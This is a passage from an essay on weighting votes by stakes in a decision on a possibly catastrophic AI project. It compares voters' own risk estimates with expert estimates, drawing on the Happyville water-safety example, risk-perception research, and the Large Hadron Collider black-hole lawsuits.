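The resemblance is only partial, because nobody can insure against extinction. In Gollier's group, timid members pass their risks to bolder ones, who gain most of the influence over the group's beliefs as a result. In a vote on a project that could kill everyone, a timid person has to keep her share of the risk. If she minds dying more than others do, her L is larger and her belief counts for more.

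Gollier's group should use an arithmetic mean if all its members have logarithmic utility, but a geometric mean if each member's appetite for a bet of a given size stays the same however rich she gets. In a community split evenly between concerned voters and sceptics, with equal appetites for risk, the arithmetic mean is 12.6 per cent, which is above break-even, and the geometric mean is 1.8 per cent, which is below it.

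### Why pessimists outweigh sceptics

A sceptic who is sure the project is safe expects to gain B, the most any voter can expect to gain. A pessimist who is nearly sure of catastrophe expects to lose nearly L. If B is 5 and L is 100, the most worried voter can therefore have up to twenty times the weight of the voter most confident of safety. Any voter with a weight above 5 must be voting to halt.

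This makes it risky to apply results from voting theory that treat stakes and opinions as separate. Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025) show in *Optimal enfranchisement* that, under some conditions, it is best to let only the people with the highest stakes vote, and to let fewer of them vote when stakes are more concentrated. One condition is that, before the vote, all voters are equally likely to hold a given opinion. This condition fails under the own-estimate rule, because a high stake reveals a person's opinion. If B is 5 and only the people with the highest stakes may vote, every voter wants to halt.

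The asymmetry also gives voters more reason to exaggerate the danger than to play it down. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, voters in a weighted ballot can do no better than vote sincerely once the weights are set. But here a voter's stated belief sets her weight. A sceptic who rounds her estimate down to zero goes from 4.9 votes to 5, while a concerned voter who claims to be certain of catastrophe goes from 21.25 to 100.

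All of this assumes that success would bring people only a modest improvement. Some people hope AI will save their lives. For a patient who thinks success would be worth as much as everything she has left, B is 100 and the break-even probability is 50 per cent. If she is as sceptical as the sceptics, she casts 99.8 votes to go ahead, which is more than four concerned voters can cast against. If just one of the 81 sceptics turned out to be such a patient, the project would go ahead, by 491 votes to 404. She would vote for it even if she thought the risk was 25 per cent, and would still cast 50 votes. (Someone who is dying also has less to lose, so her L should probably be below 100, which tips her further towards going ahead.)

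In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) thinks nearly everyone is in something like this position. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everybody's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, that person could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then lengthens their expected life if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below 97 per cent. This is the break-even formula again, with a loss L of 40 years and a gain B of 1,360, or 3,400 when L is rescaled to 100.

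With a benefit that large, the concerned voter, who puts the risk at 25 per cent, expects to gain 2,525 units and changes sides. Only people who put the risk above 97 per cent still vote to halt. Bostrom does not treat that threshold as a policy recommendation, and goes on to more cautious models. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which suggests that they value additional years less than the ones they already expect. Jones's estimates are lower partly for this kind of reason. On the middle assumption, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only to 7.1 per cent, or a B of about 8. If AI brings fast growth and also halves mortality, so that people in the model live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk is 29 per cent, or a B of about 41.

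B is also an estimate, because people disagree about what successful AI would do for them. Bostrom notes that such disagreements may be one reason why different groups want different timelines. If voters could use their own figures for the benefit as well as the risk, a sceptic who expected to live 1,400 years would cast about 3,400 votes. She would outvote 33 people who expected only the modest benefit and were certain of doom. Her vote could be this large because there is no obvious limit to the benefit a person can hope for, whereas she can't lose more than she has. If people could use their own estimates only for catastrophe, somebody else would have to decide how much success was worth to each person, and that decision could shift more votes than the dispute about risk.

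### One estimate for everyone

Suppose instead that a single figure sets everyone's weight, whether it comes from experts or from an attempt at neutrality. If people have the same L and B, the formula gives them all the same weight, whatever the figure is. With 19 concerned voters and 81 sceptics, the project goes ahead by 81 per cent to 19, just as in an ordinary referendum. A high official estimate does not help the concerned side, and a low one does not hurt it. (If the official estimate happened to equal the break-even probability exactly, everybody's weight would be zero and there would be no vote to count.)

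The estimate affects influence only when people stand to gain different amounts. Suppose an investor in the project has a B of 30, an ordinary citizen has a B of 1, and each has 100 to lose. The investor breaks even at a risk of 23 per cent and the citizen at 1 per cent. The table's last column shows how the weight would divide in a community of 10 investors and 90 citizens.

| Weighting estimate | Investor's weight | Citizen's weight | Investor's weight ÷ citizen's | Investors' share of all weight |
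|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.9 | 0.9 | 33 | 79% |
| 5% | 23.5 | 4.05 | 5.8 | 39% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 24.25 | 0.1 | 1% |

At a risk estimate of 0.1 per cent, the possible catastrophe barely affects the result, and influence follows the benefits. The investor and the citizen face the same possible loss, which reduces the investor's expected gain as the estimate rises. At 25 per cent, the expected loss nearly cancels the investor's gain, while the citizen has almost no benefit to offset hers. The two have equal weight at about 13 per cent.

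The official estimate can decide the result even if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose all 100 people privately believe it is 5 per cent. The investors then vote to go ahead and the citizens vote to halt. The investors win by 299 votes to 81 if the votes are weighted using an official estimate of 0.1 per cent, but lose by 365 to 235 if the official estimate is 5 per cent. The result changes at about 3.8 per cent, and expert estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a median of 3 per cent, while the researchers surveyed a year later had a median of 5 per cent. Both investors and citizens would therefore have good reason to care which experts a government consulted.

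It is less clear who the "investors" would be in practice. A benefit of 30 is probably too high for somebody who would gain only money, since Jones's middle assumption values even unlimited consumption at about 8. Jones finds that poorer people should be more willing than the rich to gamble on AI, because extra income does more for them. Bostrom similarly expects an earlier launch to suit the old, the sick and the poor better than people who are already comfortable. If they are right, a low official estimate would shift influence towards the people who are worst off now, provided the benefits reached them, or towards the owners of AI companies if the owners kept most of the benefits.

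### Net and gross stakes

The weights so far subtract what a person could lose from what she could gain. Adding the two instead gives her a weight of (1 − p)B + pL, which might be called her gross exposure. The choice makes little difference at an estimate of 0.1 per cent, where the investor has 27 times the citizen's weight on the gross measure and 33 times on the net one, or at 5 per cent, where she has 5.6 times and 5.8 times. It matters a great deal when the estimate is close to either person's break-even probability. At 25 per cent, just above the investor's break-even probability, she has 1.8 times the citizen's weight on the gross measure and a tenth of it on the net one. At 1 per cent, almost exactly the citizen's break-even probability, the investor has about 15 times the citizen's weight on the gross measure and thousands of times on the net one.

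Net weights shrink near break-even because the expected gain and the expected loss nearly cancel. At a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, the investor expects 22.5 from success and −25 from catastrophe, a net of −2.5. Although the project's outcome could affect her greatly, she expects to be almost as well off whether or not it goes ahead.

The net measure is the right one for picking the option that is best on the whole, because the theorem behind weighted votes requires each weight to equal the gain the voter is voting for. Suppose 60 sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and 40 other people put it at 5 per cent, all with a B of 5 and all weighted by their own estimates. The 40 are just past break-even, so each expects to lose only a quarter of a unit if the project goes ahead. Together they expect to lose 10 units, while the sceptics expect to gain 294. But with gross weights,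 each of the 40 has 9.75 votes to a sceptic's 5.1, and they halt the project by 390 votes to 306.

Netting also helps when there is a third option. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that stakes have to be measured separately for each pair of options, because someone may care a lot about A against B and hardly at all about B against C. Suppose the investors and citizens agree that going ahead now carries a 5 per cent risk, and that a delay for safety work would reduce it to 1 per cent with no other drawback. Everyone prefers the delay to going ahead now. If the choice is between the delay and a permanent halt, each citizen would gain only 0.01 units from halting, while each investor would lose 28.7. In an ordinary ballot, the 90 citizens would still outvote the investors and halt the project. With net weights, the delay wins by 287 votes to 0.9.

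All this depends on the estimate being right. Raising the official figure from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent makes the project ten times as dangerous, but cuts a citizen's net weight from 0.9 to 0.01, because she almost breaks even at 1 per cent. At that estimate, an investor has nearly 2,900 times her weight. If the true risk is 5 per cent, a modest error has left her with almost no say over something that could kill her. Gross exposure instead rises steadily from B to L as the estimate rises, for anybody with more to lose than to gain, so a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the weight.

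The two measures also reflect different ideas of what it means for a decision to affect someone. Gross exposure is the average size of the change that going ahead would make to her life, whether good or bad. Net stakes are the size of the average change, with good and bad changes offsetting each other. Angell and Huseby want a person's weight to depend only on how far a decision affects her interests, and someone equally likely to be rescued or killed is surely affected, even if the two prospects balance.

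Flanigan and colleagues compare weighting a voter by the difference between her best and worst options with weighting her by the value of her best option alone. The second method gives a large weight to someone who would do equally well under both options, but it still guarantees at least half the best possible total well-being when there are two options and nobody's well-being falls below zero. This result doesn't defend gross exposure itself, but it suggests that a measure can depart from the net stake without making the results arbitrarily bad. For a disputed risk, where the estimate is likely to be wrong, the steadiness of the gross measure may be worth some loss of accuracy.

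### People who would gain nothing

Some people would get no net benefit from successful AI, perhaps because it never reaches them or because its gains and losses cancel out. Their B is 0, so their stake is pL on either measure, and their influence depends entirely on the estimate of the risk. At 3 per cent, such a person has a weight of 3 and an investor has about 9 times as much. At 0.1 per cent, the investor has 299 times as much. If the official estimate is zero, the figure that seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave, the person with no net benefit has no stake and so, under the proportionality principle, no vote.

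Oddly, she would keep her vote if she expected successful AI to make her slightly worse off. With a B of −5, she would have a weight of 5 even at zero risk.

The own-estimate rule gives no vote to people who have nothing to gain from the project and think it poses no danger. This is fairly harmless, because they have no reason of their own to prefer either option and may not mind losing their vote. A person with nothing to gain who thinks the project has a 25 per cent chance of killing her gets 25 votes. If an official estimate of zero is used instead, she gets no vote either.

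Leaving people out of a vote can change the result. Berndt Rasmussen describes a 2006 referendum in which about 53 per cent of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a congestion tax. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, whose residents drove into the city but had no vote there, held separate referendums on roughly the same question. Across all the ballots combined, about 52.5 per cent were against the tax.

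In Stockholm, some of the excluded commuters supported the tax. But people with nothing to gain from AI will vote to halt the project if they think it carries any risk, so a risk estimate of zero removes only votes against the project from this group.

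## Happyville: residents' fears against unanimous experts

An official risk estimate of zero takes the vote away from anyone who has nothing to gain from a project, however dangerous she thinks it is. Economists have long discussed a similar conflict in an invented town where everyone fears the drinking water and every expert thinks it is safe. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine directing environmental protection in a community of 1,000 adults. Every resident believes that a naturally occurring substance in the water may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. Each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have the substance removed.

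The director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. Several of them work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at doses far higher than the residents receive. They cannot prove it is harmless, but each would stake their reputation on it. The director has explained this to the residents repeatedly and well, but they distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

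Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which puts the annual benefit of removing the substance at $1,000,000. Measured by the number of cancers prevented, the benefit is zero. Portney allows that the answer may lie somewhere in between, but he doesn't give one of his own.

He then supposes that a company polluted the water, that the $1,000 figure comes from a survey, and that the company faces a lawsuit. Would somebody who put the benefits at $1,000,000 also make the company pay $1,000,000 a year in damages?

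Damages are harder to accept because they take money from a company over a belief that all ten experts reject, whereas residents who pay for their own water treatment bear the cost of their own mistake, if it is one.

The same difference appears in a vote weighted by stakes. Suppose residents vote on whether to pay $600 a year each for treatment. Each would gain $400 by their own estimate but lose $600 by the experts' estimate. All 1,000 vote in favour, so treatment wins whichever estimate sets the weights. Treatment would lose only if the experts' estimate replaced the residents' votes. Now suppose the company's owner also votes and would have to pay the $600,000 instead. If the residents' estimate sets the weights, they have $1,000,000 at stake and outvote him, but if the experts' estimate does, they have nothing at stake and he decides alone.

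(A vote on cash damages would be a tie. The residents would gain exactly what the company lost, whatever was in the water, so the decision would have to rest on something else, such as whether the company had done wrong.)

### A regulator who believes the experts

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, model a town whose citizens wrongly believe that their water is contaminated, and ask when a benevolent director would invest in cleaning it. A populist director maximises social welfare as calculated from the citizens' beliefs, while a paternalist uses his own. The populist invests. The paternalist expects no health benefit from the investment, but he may still make it because he has to take into account how citizens respond to regulation.

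Suppose, for example, that each frightened resident spends $400 a year on bottled water but still washes and cooks with tap water. The paternalist thinks the $400 is wasted but has failed to persuade anyone. If a treatment system costs $300 per resident and gets people to drink tap water again, each of them is $100 better off, so he builds it even though he doesn't expect it to prevent any cancers. If the system cost $600 per resident, he would refuse, but the populist would still build it because each resident values it at $1,000.

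The paternalist's plan works only if residents trust the treatment system more than they trust the officials who run it. Happyville's residents seem to, since they are demanding one. Similarly, *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) finds that in countries where people are less trusting, governments regulate more and citizens want more regulation, even though they know their officials are corrupt.

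Underestimating a danger can also change what a regulator should do. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the change in policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger.

These results make the expert-estimate rule less harsh than it looks. A planner who uses experts' probability of catastrophe can still count what people do because their own estimates differ. Someone who expects AI to end the world may stop saving for old age, and she will be poor if the world survives. That loss is part of her stake even if the official risk is zero, provided that halting the project would have kept her saving.

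### Reasons to respect the residents' estimate

Real publics and experts disagree in much the same way. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a late-1980s project that compared the public's view of environmental problems with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency's own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated as a high concern. The experts rated indoor radon and indoor air pollution high, but the public put both at the bottom of its list. The agency, which ran the project, noticed that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's concerns.

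Sunstein is reviewing a collection of essays by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who has spent much of his career studying why experts and ordinary people disagree about risk. Slovic argues that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect, that risk is more than a matter of numbers, and that good regulation should be democratic as well as technocratic.

One reason to agree with him is that choosing what to count involves a value judgement. If a coal mine replaces most of its workers with machines, deaths per tonne of coal may fall while deaths per worker rise. An expert who reports only deaths per tonne makes the mine look safer without saying anything false. AI forecasts involve the same kind of choice, since an estimate of extinction risk leaves out permanent disempowerment, which some people fear nearly as much.

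This argument gives less support to the residents of Happyville. Sunstein quotes Joseph Biden, then a senator, saying in 1994 that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but fear reactors more. Biden thought it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change such values. But the people he described accept the experts' numbers and also care about something else, while the residents of Happyville reject the numbers. Biden's point supports letting people decide how bad a nuclear accident would be (L in the formula for stakes), but not how likely it is (p).

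The residents' distrust is a better reason to respect their estimate of p. People who can't check a laboratory test have to judge whoever reports it, and they can reasonably give less weight to someone they think unreliable. Portney makes the residents' distrust look excessive by including campaigners among the ten assessors, but the residents hear the result from an official, whom they may also distrust.

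People may also know things that experts have not taken into account. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives the example of breast cancer, where a patient may base her estimate of her own risk on facts that the treatment guidelines leave out. This argument is weaker for a shared danger like extinction, because the probability is the same for everybody and few people have private information about it. Employees of AI companies may be an exception.

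### Fear as a harm in itself

Being frightened is unpleasant even when there is nothing to fear. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, accounts for this in a framework for public policy where a person's expected well-being depends on both the objective risk and the risk she perceives. In this framework, cleaning Happyville's water has some benefit even if the experts are right. That benefit is probably worth less than $1,000,000, because much of what the residents are offering to pay is for protection from cancer, which the cleaning would not provide.

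It is hard to say how much of the $1,000 is for relief from fear. If the residents wanted only relief, a fake treatment plant would serve them just as well, as long as nobody found out. They would presumably be furious if they found out, which suggests that they mainly want to be safe.

Counting fear as part of a person's stake in AI has an odd result. Take a voter in the worked example who stands to gain 5 from the project, and suppose an official estimate of 0.1 per cent sets the weights. She has a weight of 4.9. If living with the project would frighten her badly enough to cost her 2 units of well-being, her expected gain falls to 2.9, and so does her weight. She votes to halt, and counting her fear has made that vote count for less. (Gross exposure, which adds gains and losses together, would instead raise her weight from about 5 to about 7.)

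Counting fear also rewards anyone who can frighten people, whether or not the danger is real.

### Reasons to follow the experts

Sunstein admires Slovic's research but thinks it mostly shows that ordinary people judge risk badly. They tend to rely on the availability heuristic, judging an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. In one study Sunstein describes, Slovic told people how many Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, which get a lot of publicity, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. People who live on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood lately.

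These mistakes are about numbers that anyone can look up, so they are hard to defend as a different set of values. Sunstein concludes that policy should generally follow the evidence. He grants that the heuristic is often sensible for people who know little, and that officials use it too.

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people who feel intensely about a danger can focus on the bad outcome and almost entirely ignore how likely it is. Reason's *Fear Factor* describes an experiment by Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students said they would pay four times as much to avoid the same one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about the horrors of cancer. The $1,000 that each resident of Happyville would pay may therefore be a poor measure of how likely they think cancer is.

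Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how such errors can spread through a whole society. After a striking event, a few people say publicly that something is dangerous. Others who know little about it take this as evidence and come to believe it too. Still others keep their doubts quiet because they want approval. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily examples come to mind, and the more plausible it seems. Eventually nearly everybody may hold the same belief, even a fanciful one. Every adult in Happyville could have come to fear the water this way.

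Some people, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, start these cascades on purpose. Environmental organisations point to disasters such as Chernobyl to win support for tighter regulation, and people acting for corporations publicise huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and Kuran and Sunstein do not want to suppress them. They suggest giving civil servants more protection from public pressure, and giving the public an easy-to-use scientific database about risks.

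The own-estimate rule would make these campaigns more rewarding. In the worked vote, a campaigner who moves one person from 0.1 per cent to 25 per cent changes the balance by 26 votes, more than the combined weight of five sceptics. A company that reassures a worried voter gains just as much. If each person had one vote, either change would shift the balance by two.

The rule also makes the size of a mistake matter more. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* points out that when people choose for themselves between two options, how well they do depends on how often their estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, not on how far apart the two are. The same is true of a single vote in an ordinary ballot. If the true risk of the AI project is 10 per cent and a voter thinks it is 60, she votes to halt, as she would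 have if she had known the true risk. But under the own-estimate rule, her mistake raises her weight from 5.5 to 58.

Beliefs about risk already influence which policies people support. In a survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for regulation aimed at safety rather than innovation. Unlike equal voting, the own-estimate rule would also let those beliefs decide how much each person's support counts.

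### Would people correct themselves?

A defender of expert estimates can say that overruling the residents still respects them, because they would agree with the experts if they thought harder. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, explain that this defence depends on the theory that mistaken beliefs about risk are blunders caused by mental shortcuts. Much research supports this theory. For example, people who rely more on intuition are more likely to believe in homeopathy.

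Many political disagreements about risk don't fit this theory. In surveys that Christiansen and Hallsson cite, 79 per cent of liberal Democrats in the United States but only 15 per cent of conservative Republicans accepted that people are warming the climate. Yet people who deny this are also likely to agree with scientists that nuclear power is safe. If one side simply thought less carefully, it should disagree with scientists about everything. A rival theory, cultural cognition, holds that people reason carefully about evidence, but in ways that protect their group's values, so asking them to reason more may not bring them closer together.

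The legal scholar Dan Kahan and others conclude that a democracy should treat beliefs about risk much as it treats values. Christiansen and Hallsson think this is largely wrong, though they also find problems with Sunstein's preference for leaving policy to experts who weigh costs and benefits. Their doubt about Kahan's view seems justified. A person's values may explain why she believes a chemical causes cancer, but they don't affect whether it does, and other people have to live with the policy.

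Neither theory fits the residents of Happyville very well. They have heard the evidence many times, so their belief isn't a hasty mistake, and they all share it, so it doesn't divide them into camps. They don't trust the people presenting the evidence. The director might do better to let them choose their own assessors and watch the tests.

Feelings also affect beliefs about benefits. Christiansen and Hallsson describe an "affect heuristic": people who hear that an unfamiliar technology is very risky tend to conclude that it isn't very useful either, and people who hear that it is useful tend to conclude that it is safe. If voters could supply their own figures for risk and benefit, a general liking for AI would affect both. A sceptic whose enthusiasm led her to put the benefit at 10 instead of 5 would double her weight.

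### Existential risk as an argument against equal votes

Sunstein worries mostly about publics that fear small dangers too much, whereas Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, worry that voters will neglect large ones. They address the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they didn't know who they would be in society, or even which generation they would belong to. Rawls thought people in that position would insist on equal political liberty, including one person, one vote.

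Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would care a great deal about existential risk, by which they mean the risk of extinction or permanent oppression. Anyone who might belong to a later generation would want earlier ones to have guarded against it. Most of these risks are distant, individually unlikely and hard to understand. Democracies seem poorly suited to handling them, because voters have little reason to become informed or correct their political beliefs, and politicians who want re-election favour benefits that arrive soon. The people choosing the principles would therefore have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to allow experiments with other liberal systems, such as giving more power to better-informed voters or choosing legislators by lottery.

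They illustrate this with a man who must bet on several horse races without time to study the horses. He sees one young horse hobble past with three legs in casts. The others might be in even worse shape, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

Porter and Gibbons don't say which system would reduce existential risk most, and they don't rule out that it would be democracy. They also leave open whether other considerations, such as the self-respect that equal votes give people, outweigh the reason they have found. One objection is that existing democracies seem to do better than existing autocracies. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democratic institutions explain this, and add that an untried system might do better still.

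Porter and Gibbons's argument allows weighted votes but doesn't favour any of the three rules. If voters neglect dangers they have never seen, they would presumably state low probabilities for them, and the own-estimate rule would build that neglect into the weights. This seems to be a reason to prefer experts. AI is an awkward case, though, because Rawls allows the people choosing the principles to use only general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons accept that people can reasonably debate whether misaligned AI is an existential risk at all, and they base their argument on less disputed dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A government choosing whose estimate of AI risk to use has no such agreed fact to start from.

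The availability heuristic could push the public's estimate of AI risk in either direction. Nobody can remember a human extinction, which should make one seem unlikely, but many people have seen one in a film, which could make it seem more likely.

### Why people would overstate the risk

Portney's director knows how much the residents would actually pay, but real governments don't. In the lawsuit, the figure comes from a survey, and residents who expect the company to pay lose nothing by naming a larger sum.

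The own-estimate rule has the same weakness. In the worked vote, a person who claims that the risk is 99 per cent gets almost 99 votes, about as many as 20 sceptics have together. Five such people can outvote 95 sceptics by 495 to 465 and halt the project. People who are barely worried gain the most, proportionally, from exaggerating. Someone who honestly puts the risk at 5 per cent is just past break-even and has a quarter of a vote, so claiming 99 per cent multiplies her weight by nearly 400. Nobody could show that she was lying, and discarding all very high estimates would silence the people who sincerely hold them.

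Forecasting tournaments usually keep people honest with a scoring rule. A common one fines each forecaster the square of her error. If she states a probability q, the fine is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the probability is p expects a fine of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q equals p. She does best by saying what she thinks.

This fails for extinction, because nobody will be there to pay or collect the fine if it happens. Only the second term is left, and it is smallest when q is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would state zero whatever she believed. If the world survived, the organisers could fine voters who had stated high risks, to offset the temptation to exaggerate. The fine would deter people who privately expected to survive, but hardly anyone who was nearly certain of doom. To make honesty the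 best policy, the organisers would also have to know how much each voter valued her influence. And if they waited until 2100 to collect, most of the voters would be dead.

A bet can partly solve the problem by paying the pessimist in advance. Suppose a sceptic gives her $100 now, and she promises to repay him in 75 years if humanity still exists. At 3 per cent interest, $100 grows to about $918. If she puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent, she could promise about $1,224 and still expect to break even. But somebody who saw no risk and could borrow only at 3.4 per cent would accept almost the same terms. Over 75 years, a small difference in interest rates can affect the terms as much as a large difference in beliefs, so it is hard to infer beliefs from the bet. Both sides must also trust that her heirs will pay.

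Reciprocal scoring, the method used in the 2022 tournament, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so the organisers can work out the scores as soon as everyone has answered. If forecasters expect the others to take the question seriously and can't coordinate with them, studying the evidence is a sensible way to predict their answers. The method therefore gives people a reason to think hard about a question even when nobody will ever be able to check the forecasts against the outcome.

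Scoring voters on how well they predict other people's forecasts does not make them honest about their own beliefs. A voter could predict everybody else perfectly and still report 99 per cent as her own estimate. If the organisers instead scored her own estimate by how close it came to other people's, she would have a reason to report whatever she expected the average to be. Estimates would then move towards a single figure, and the own-estimate rule would become a rule with one estimate for all. A lone voter who had noticed a real danger would score worse for reporting it. Voters who shared a goal could also agree in advance on what to say, which forecasters with nothing at stake have less reason to do.

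Reciprocal scoring is probably more useful for choosing experts, because it rewards people who understand how others see the evidence. But experts who know that their estimate will set everyone's weight may distort it too. When investors and ordinary citizens voted on the AI project, the result changed at an official estimate of 3.8 per cent, so an expert who believed the risk was 3 per cent but wanted the project halted would have to overstate it by only about 0.8 percentage points.

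### When the ten assessors disagree

Happyville is a hard case for the own-estimate rule because, in Portney's example, the experts are unanimous, the substance has been tested directly, and some of the assessors work for an employer that would have liked to find a danger. Few AI experts have so little stake in the answer, and nobody can test for extinction the way toxicologists test a substance, by giving laboratory animals larger doses.

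Suppose instead that seven assessors found the water harmless and three thought it would give one resident in ten cancer. The median estimate of the risk would be zero and the mean would be 3 per cent. A director who promised to follow the experts would have to choose between these figures, and the residents would reasonably ask why their side of a scientific dispute should automatically lose. Three of the best risk assessors in the world would share their fear, so it would no longer be an obvious error.

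AI experts are at least this divided, and the public isn't clearly more frightened than they are. When the college graduates surveyed for the 2022 tournament answered in percentages, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was slightly below the AI experts'. Sunstein's advice to follow science over the public gives little guidance when scientists disagree with one another more than the typical scientist disagrees with the public.

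## The Large Hadron Collider lawsuits: experts judging their own experiment

Portney's ten assessors agreed with one another and had nothing to gain from calling the water safe. The physicists who vouched for the Large Hadron Collider agreed almost as completely, but many of them had spent years waiting for it to start. CERN, a European laboratory near Geneva, uses the collider to smash protons together at close to the speed of light in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres around. In the months before CERN first switched it on in 2008, people in Hawaii and Europe asked courts to stop it because they believed it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

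The idea that the Large Hadron Collider could make black holes came from physicists. In 1999, during a similar scare about a collider in New York State, a panel of physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make one. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how two teams of theorists undermined this assurance in 2001 by showing that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, could make tiny black holes if space has hidden extra dimensions. A study group appointed by CERN replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a leading expert on it questioned the theory. CERN later set up another panel.

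### The argument from cosmic rays

The new panel's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relies mainly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that strike the Earth and every other object in the universe. Some of them collide with more energy than the collider can produce, yet the Earth and the stars have survived. The panel estimates that the natural collisions on Earth so far amount to about 100,000 times the collider's whole planned programme, and those across the visible universe to about 10³¹ times.

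A cosmic ray, however, hits something that is standing still, so a black hole made that way would keep moving and might pass straight through the planet. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and a black hole could be slow enough to stay. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) summarises a long technical paper in which the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this problem. Certain white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, would trap even a fast-moving black hole. Astronomers can still see these white dwarfs, so such black holes either don't form or do no damage. In the scenarios that these observations don't rule out, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

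Johnson presents this history as a series of confident assurances that physicists later abandoned, which is a little unfair to the 2008 report. In it, Ellis and colleagues still expected any black hole to evaporate, and added arguments that would hold even if it didn't.

### What the courts did

In the lawsuits described in *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), no court considered whether the collider was dangerous. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN's treaty with Switzerland makes it immune from legal process there. In Germany, plaintiffs tried to force the government to use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. They lost, and in 2009 took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for an emergency halt with a short email that gave no reasons.

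In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider. Wagner had already tried to stop a collider in New York. The two men, who had no lawyer, argued that the government first had to publish an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too slight to bring the project under the law they relied on. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

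When Cartlidge wrote in February 2010, none of the suits had produced a decision on the merits, so the courts had neither accepted nor rejected the experts' estimate. By declining to decide, they left the choice with CERN, whose own scientists had done most of the estimating.

### Why the usual legal tests fail

Johnson asks what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. American courts can sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company's digging because a landslide might hit a train. The judges accepted that the odds were against a disaster, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that would forbid anything with a risk of death above zero.

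One common test for granting a temporary halt before trial is whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions and the balance of hardships tips sharply in her favour. Halting the collider would idle thousands of workers and delay discoveries for years, but a black hole would kill everybody. The balance therefore always favours the plaintiff, and the case depends on whether her question is serious. A judge might have to decide whether it is ten days after the suit begins. John Ellis, the CERN theorist on the 2008 panel, seemed to think that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists from other fields.

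Putting a price on each outcome doesn't help much. If extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the risk is zero but infinite when the risk is one in a trillion, although a physicist might describe both as no significant risk. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner instead valued extinction at $600 trillion and calculated that the New York collider would leave society $100 million worse off. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that seemed just as reasonable and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He then tried $5 million per life, a value economists infer from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, which raises the loss from extinction to $30 quadrillion. At the risk Posner assumed, one in a million over ten years, the expected loss would be $30 billion, many times what the machine cost.

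Judges usually turn to expert witnesses at this point. An American judge deciding whether scientific testimony is reliable enough to hear considers, among other things, whether scientists in the field generally accept it. This strongly favoured CERN, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that the field had misjudged its own experiment, so its agreement could hardly settle the matter. Johnson writes that experts in such a case are "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and most of the others know somebody who does.

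Four of the 2008 report's five authors worked at CERN, as did Mangano. Giddings had an approved visiting position there. Johnson thinks there would have been a huge scandal if a drug company had relied on such a panel to show that its product was safe.

### Two ways an expert's interest matters

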